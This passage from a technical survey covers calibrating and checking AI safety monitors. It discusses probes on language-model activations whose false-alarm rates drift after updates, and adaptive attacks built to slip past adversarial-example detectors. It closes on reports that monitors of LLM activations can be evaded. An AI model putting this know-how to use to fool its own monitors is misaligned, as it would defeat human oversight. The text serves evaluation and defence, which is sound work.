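The bell curve also implies that the same shift multiplies the false-alarm rate more at stricter thresholds. A shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 5% rate about sevenfold, to 36%, and a 0.1% rate about 37-fold, to 3.7%. The measured rates were also more stable at a 5% threshold, where false alarms rose only about fivefold in the worst case and the number of cells where the rate at least doubled or halved fell from 11 to six. An operator who chooses a very low rate because of the base-rate arithmetic therefore has more reason to check it after every update.

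### Checking a probe after an update

Shire and Kim compared several ways to find out whether an update has damaged a probe's threshold. The ranking check scores stored prompts that have labels, and it raises an alarm if the AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is now below 0.70. The general distribution check applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the scores of stored benign prompts before and after the update. A third check estimates the false-alarm rate from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, on the assumption that they follow a bell curve. If T is the threshold and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the ratio of the new rate to the old one is

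[1 − Φ((T − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ_old)/σ_old)]

The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For example, suppose the threshold is 2.33. If the mean rises from 0 to 0.4 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1, the estimated rate rises from 1% to 4%, a fourfold increase that sets off the alarm.

The checks were tested on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. On average, about 103 of these were damaging, defined in the table as cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

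| Check | Damaging updates caught | Harmless updates cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking (AUROC) | 1.9% | 100% |
| General distribution test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of benign prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The ranking check is nearly useless for this purpose, since it caught only two of about 103 damaging cases. The general test caught the most but also flagged almost half of the harmless ones, because it reacts to a change anywhere in the distribution, whereas only changes near the threshold affect false alarms. Estimating the rate gave the best balance between catching damaging cases and not flagging harmless ones, although simply counting the benign prompts above the threshold worked about as well. The percentages are less precise than they look, because the 156 combinations come from only seven updates, and layers of the same model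 tend to change together.

Comparing activations directly can miss a change in the false alarm rate. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, false alarms tripled even though a standard measure of similarity between their activations never fell below 0.993, where 1 is a perfect match.

An operator can also watch the share of live traffic that the monitor flags, which is close to the false-alarm rate when attacks are rare. A jump in that share on the day of an update would suggest that the threshold is off, but a slow rise could also mean that attacks have become more common.

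### Re-setting the threshold

To correct the false-alarm rate, the operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, sorts the new scores, and takes the tenth highest of 1,000 as the new threshold. This requires no labeling or changes to the probe. In all nine cells of the first phase, it brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Any single reset threshold still has the sampling error that comes from using 1,000 prompts.

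The operator needs the prompts themselves because their old scores can't be used with the new model. As with any threshold, the prompts must resemble current traffic. The reference set must also contain only benign prompts, because harmful ones can push the new threshold so high that the monitor misses most attacks.

Checks that use only stored benign prompts require running those prompts through the updated model, which is also the main work of resetting the threshold. An operator might therefore skip the checks and reset the threshold after every update. However, the checks still show how much an update changed the model, and a large change is a reason to test detection again.

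Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the detection rate. After the Mistral update, even with the reset threshold, detection of harmful prompts fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on the first dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the second. The AUROC on the second dataset fell by only 0.004, so detection at the threshold in use can drop considerably while the ranking barely changes. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose.

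Realignment, which maps the new activations back onto the old ones, was less reliable. It kept the AUROC high, but one version missed the target false-alarm rate by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case tested, and another missed it by that much in about half the cases.

An operator without stored benign prompts could set the new threshold on unlabelled traffic so that it flags the same share of prompts as before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, but failed when the harmful share rose to 5%. The extra attacks used up most of the fixed quota of alarms and pushed the threshold up, so detection on the main dataset fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

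### A low rate per step can still mean constant warnings

A monitor for robots shows the same gap between ranking and false alarms, even without a model update. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In simulated tasks, covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren trained a linear probe to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed episodes, the probe distinguished those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

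They then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with unaltered images. A warning began when two steps in a row crossed the threshold, and it lasted three steps. Warnings were active in only 2.63% of steps, but an average of 3.32 began per episode. These figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, so a 5% rate per step allows about 19 crossings per episode. A robot that stopped to ask for help at every warning would interrupt an ordinary task about three times.

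Some of those warnings may have been justified, because the robot also failed 43 of 100 tasks when nothing covered the image. But the threshold was tested on the same runs used to set it, and Mahato and Ren caution that the resulting false-alarm rate is not an independent estimate. The AUROC is probably too high, since the training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions. When the camera image shook instead of being partly covered, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

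The operator could avoid some of this trouble by setting the threshold for whole episodes. Each step is another chance of a false alarm, as with repeated drift tests, so Gao calibrates on the highest score in each benign case. For the robot, the operator would record the highest level that two consecutive steps both reached in each normal episode. With 100 independent episodes and a limit of 5%, Gao's rule would set the threshold at the second highest of these values. Warnings in normal episodes would then be rare, but Mahato and Ren's results don't show how many failures the probe would still catch. With the same number of cases and limit, Gao's AgentDojo probe caught only two of 38.

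## Whether the checks hold against inputs designed to avoid them

A threshold set on benign inputs controls false alarms, but attackers can still search for harmful inputs that score below it. Researchers who call a detector robust may be making any of the following claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It catches known attacks, of the kinds used to fit it | New examples of the same kinds of attack | Fomin's probe with every dataset in training: AUROC 0.996 |
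| It catches new kinds of attack | Attacks that played no part in fitting or tuning | The same probe on datasets left out of training: AUROC 0.912 |
| It catches adaptive attacks, built with knowledge of it | Attacks that search for inputs that both do harm and escape the detector | PAIR adapted to Gradient Cuff: rejections on Vicuna fell from 69% to 36% |

A detector can fail on a new attack even if the attack wasn't designed to evade it, as GradSafe did on Crescendo. Passing such a test is less informative than failing it. The automated red teaming of Gemini's probes rewrote each attack only once, so even a perfect result would not have shown whether the probes hold against an attacker who keeps searching for a way past them. A detector fitted only on benign inputs may also have been tuned on some of the attacks. FreqMask-KM's designers chose its settings by comparing AUROC on certain attacks,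 so those attacks were not entirely new to it.

### What a sound adaptive test reports

An attack on a guarded classifier succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the input and the detector raises no alarm. Separate success rates for the two can mislead. If the classifier mislabels 60 of 100 attacked images and the detector misses 50, anywhere from 10 to 50 images could get past both. Researchers should therefore report the joint success rate at a stated false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything stops every attack. They should also report what the attacker knew and how far the attacker could change an input.

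Any detector can look strong if the search for inputs that evade it is weak. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist for avoiding common mistakes, and a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which is about training image classifiers, goes through it item by item. The items include reporting accuracy on unaltered inputs, trying several different attacks, showing that the attacks have converged, and comparing them with random search. If random search finds more successful inputs than an attack that follows the gradient, the gradient attack isn't working properly, and its failures aren't evidence of robustness.

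The checklist describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. For example, the other paper's answer under "precise threat model" lists features that the defence lacks, such as a detector, but leaves out what the attacker knows and may change. Even a careful adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may exist.

### NeuroTrace and new kinds of attack

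In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) test whether a detector trained on some attacks also catches others. For each input, they record a graph of the classifier's forward pass. Each node represents one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel (the responses of a single filter), and stores the mean, length and sparsity of its activation. Edges connect each node to the nodes it feeds in later layers and carry the learned weights. The graph leaves out nodes with weak activations, so its shape depends on the input. The graph for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges.

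A second network, trained on labelled graphs, then classifies each graph as benign or attacked. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the graph as a record of information flow, but its edge weights are the same for every input, and only the activations and the choice of which nodes to keep change. They defer the experiments that would show whether the edges help, so a probe on the same activations might detect attacks equally well.

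The image tests used six attacks on CIFAR-10. Three were white-box attacks, which use the classifier's weights to compute gradients, and three were black-box attacks, which do not.

| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Accuracy | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The same one | 96.8–99.0% | 89–99% |
| All six | Each of the six | 99.8–100% | 100% |
| White-box | Black-box | 98.3% | 93–100% |
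| Black-box | White-box | 96.7–100% | 97–100% |

Only the last two rows concern new attacks, and they rest on very little data. All their percentages are consistent with a test of 30 benign and 30 attacked images per attack. With 30 benign images, a false-alarm rate of 1% means there were no false alarms. The results for the black-box attacks imply one false alarm in 30 for each attack, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%.

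The attacks were also new only in how they searched. SPSA, a black-box attack, uses queries to estimate much the same gradient that PGD computes directly. All six attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test benign images with random noise of that size, so the detector may be responding partly to any large change. The results are good evidence that detection transfers between search methods under these conditions, but weak evidence about smaller changes.

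Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test their detector against attacks that target it, and they call such tests a crucial next step. They recommend the method for offline audits. They measured graph extraction at 16 to 21 seconds per image, although their paper elsewhere gives 15 to 25 milliseconds.

### Looking for a few large shifts between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, attacked their own detector. The detector is based on the hypothesis that an adversarial change to an image grows sharply at only a few layers. To check this, they compared images with altered copies and measured how much the difference in activations grew from each layer to the next. Growth exceeded its normal limit at one or more layers in 87.5% of attacked copies and 3.6% of copies with harmless alterations (crops, flips and noise). In the attacked copies, the largest jump accounted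 for 70% of the total on average.

A monitor can't make this comparison because it never receives the original image. Yun and colleagues therefore use two signals that can be computed from only the image being checked.

Recovery Testing (RT) checks whether the layers agree with one another. Small networks, fitted to benign images, learn to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. If the reconstruction errors at n layers are e₁ to eₙ, and H is the entropy of their softmax, the score is

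RT = (log n − H) × log(mean error)

The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and grows when one layer's error is much larger than the rest. For example, the errors (3, 3, 3) and (1, 1, 7) both have a mean of 3, but their scores are 0 and 1.17.

Logit-layer Testing (LT) checks whether the prediction is stable. It applies a few transformations to the image, which are trained to alter the intermediate activations of benign images but hardly affect their predictions. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot relative to the activations, and it gives more weight to images that the classifier labels with low confidence.

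The combined score, RLT, converts both signals to a standard normal scale, using benign images, and adds their squares:

RLT = RT² + LT²

If the two signals were independent, the threshold for 5% false alarms would be about 6. An image whose signals were 2 and 1.5 standard deviations from their means would score 2² + 1.5² = 6.25 and set off the alarm, although neither signal would do so alone. Because the score squares each deviation, an unusually low signal also counts as suspicious, so an attacker has to make both signals look ordinary rather than just small.

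On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 classifier, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.960 for Square, a black-box attack, to 0.9999 for AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught 99.3% of PGD images, 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM images. The AutoAttack results are hard to reconcile, because the detector missed 6.1% of those images even at a 50% false alarm rate, which limits the AUROC in that test to 0.969. The two AUROC figures probably come from different versions of the detector or different test conditions.

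### What happened when the attack targeted the detector

Yun and colleagues then let the attacker use the full detector. One attack adjusts the pixels to minimise

−L + λ × RLT

where L is the classifier's loss on the correct label. The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second rewards a normal detector score, with λ setting the balance. Another attack, Orthogonal-PGD, keeps the two aims apart by working with perpendicular directions, so it needs no λ. In the table, the defence stops an attack if the classifier still answers correctly or the detector flags the image. All attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

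| Attack | Targets the detector | Stopped at 5% false alarms | Stopped at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | no | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| SimBA, 1,000 queries | no | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | yes | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Combined objective, λ = 0.25 | yes | 23.4% | 74.8% |
| Combined objective, λ = 1 | yes | 20.7% | 68.5% |

Less than 1% of ordinary PGD attacks got through, compared with 77% to 79% of attacks with the combined objective. Even if an operator were willing to flag half of all benign images, a quarter to a third of the combined-objective attacks would still get through. SimBA, which uses no gradients, queried only the classifier, so its result is evidence about new attacks rather than attacks designed to avoid the checks.

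The true worst case may be lower than 20.7%. The attack grew stronger as λ rose to the largest value tested, so a larger value might have been more effective. Each run also had only 50 steps. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the attack puts the detector under substantial stress and leave stronger searches and more restarts to later work.

The detector stopped 33.7% of Orthogonal-PGD attacks when it used both signals, but only about 17% when it used one. BEYOND, an earlier method that relies on a large external model, stopped 13.8% of the same attacks. BEYOND did better when the limit on pixel changes was about a third as large, stopping 88.4% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with the detector's 75.4%.

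### Why the attacker's two aims can conflict

To get a wrong answer, the attack has to change the last layers enough to produce another class. The earlier layers may then no longer match the recovery networks' predictions, which raises RT. Bringing the layers back into agreement can partly undo the misclassification.

Yun and colleagues measured this conflict on 1,000 images for which ordinary PGD had succeeded. For each image, they computed the gradients of the misclassification term and the RT term with respect to the pixels. The median cosine between the two gradients was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. A small step that strengthened the wrong answer therefore usually also made RT more likely to flag the image.

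But a small step can help with both of the attacker's aims unless the cosine between their directions is −1. If the cosine is c, a step in the direction halfway between them makes progress on each aim at √((1 + c)/2) times the rate of an equally long step devoted to that aim alone. For c = −0.76, this ratio is 0.35, so at such a point the conflict slows the attacker down but does not prevent progress on both aims.

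The measurements also come from the final images of PGD attacks that ignored the detector, and an adaptive attack takes a different path. On clean images, where the search usually begins, the median cosine was −0.03, so there was almost no conflict. For LT, there was little conflict even on the attacked images, where the median cosine between its gradient and that of the misclassification term was 0.09. Once the classifier gives a wrong answer, an attacker can also accept lower confidence in that answer to reduce the detector score.

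A guarantee would have to cover every image within the permitted distance, but gradients at 1,000 points give information only about the area immediately around them. This limitation matters in practice, as nearly four in five attacks in the adaptive test succeeded despite the conflict.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly. A detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2, though the classifier may be far too slow to use.

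The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either gives a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The new classifier handles an image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
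3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search in step 2 must find an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The system is robust up to distance ε, so if it accepts x′, the label is correct.

For example, suppose images lie along a line, with a cat at position 0 and ε = 8. The system labels images "cat" up to position 3, rejects those from there to 8, and labels those beyond 8 "dog". If the attacker moves the image to 4, the system rejects it and searches 4 in each direction, from 0 to 8, where the only label is "cat". If the attacker moves it to 5, the search extends to 9 and may return "dog", so the guarantee only covers moves of up to half of ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which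 can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The search is usually intractable for a neural network. The result is still informative because the new classifier needs more computation at inference but no extra training data. Tramèr knows of no way to make a classifier robust by adding computation alone, and cites evidence that the limiting factor is data. A detector with surprisingly good results therefore implies that a classifier with equally surprising robustness exists.

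### Using the theorem to check a claim

To apply the theorem to published results, Tramèr adds up the ways a system can fail:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + error rate on clean images)

The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied the existence of classifiers more robust than the best then available. For example, the results that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 for their Mahalanobis detector, which covered changes of up to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best existing classifier reached 59%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only attacks that were not adapted to the detector, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

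Even a test with adaptive attacks can overstate a detector's robustness. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested their detector against adaptive attacks on handwritten digits and reported that it missed at most 5% of them at a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. But the attacks were allowed to change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often have submitted a genuine image of another digit, which no detector should flag, so the attack they tested was evidently far from the strongest one.

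The same calculation applies to the two newer detectors. When trained and tested on PGD, NeuroTrace missed 0.5% of attacks and flagged 4% of clean images, and the classifier got about 5% of clean images wrong. If those rates held for every attack of up to 30% of the pixel range, there would have to be a classifier with at least 90% accuracy against attacks of up to 15%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy against attacks of up to about 5%. Ben Hmida and colleagues don't claim that the rates hold for every attack, and the theorem is a strong reason not to assume they do.

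With RLT, the system correctly classified and accepted 88.7% of clean images and let through 0.7% of ordinary PGD attacks. If no attack could do better, this would imply a classifier with at least 88% accuracy at 4/255, while the best classifier Tramèr found had 79%. The adaptive test confirmed that the ordinary result was far from the worst case.

Yun and colleagues also combined RLT with a classifier trained on adversarial images, and this system stopped at least 93.3% of adaptive attacks with a 5% false alarm rate. If that classifier was as accurate on clean images as the ordinary one (92.5%), the result implies about 81% accuracy at 4/255. The figure would be lower if adversarial training reduced clean accuracy, as it often does. The claim could be true, but the implied accuracy is close to that of the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, and the evidence comes from the same 50-step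 attack. The claim should be tested with stronger attacks before anyone relies on it.

The theorem doesn't prove that a claim of robust detection is false, since the detector may be a real breakthrough. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects an image if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern well. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% accuracy at ε = 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at ε = 8/255.

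### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof adds two distances, so it works only for measures of change that allow this. Tramèr's counterexample is the adversarial patch, where the attacker may alter one small area of an image. Changing only the top left corner or only the bottom right takes a small patch. Changing both takes a patch that covers most of the image, so two small changes can combine into a very large one.

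An AUROC alone isn't enough for the calculation, which needs error rates at a particular threshold. A proof that robust classification would take too much computation also doesn't rule out a robust detector, because the classifier built from that detector may be slow.

Changing a single word in a language model's prompt can change the right answer, so the answer to a similar prompt is not a reliable guide, whereas an image of a cat normally still shows a cat after a small change to its pixels. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) describes a related difference. When two systems label the same image differently, at least one is wrong, but two different replies to a prompt may both be right. A proof that relies on disagreement to reveal errors can therefore work for classification and fail for text generation.

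A probe that labels a language model's prompts as harmful or benign is itself a classifier, and there is no simpler detection task to use instead. Researchers have built inputs that defeat detectors based on language-model activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an attacker who could also train the model evaded a single-layer monitor almost every time with two of three attacks.
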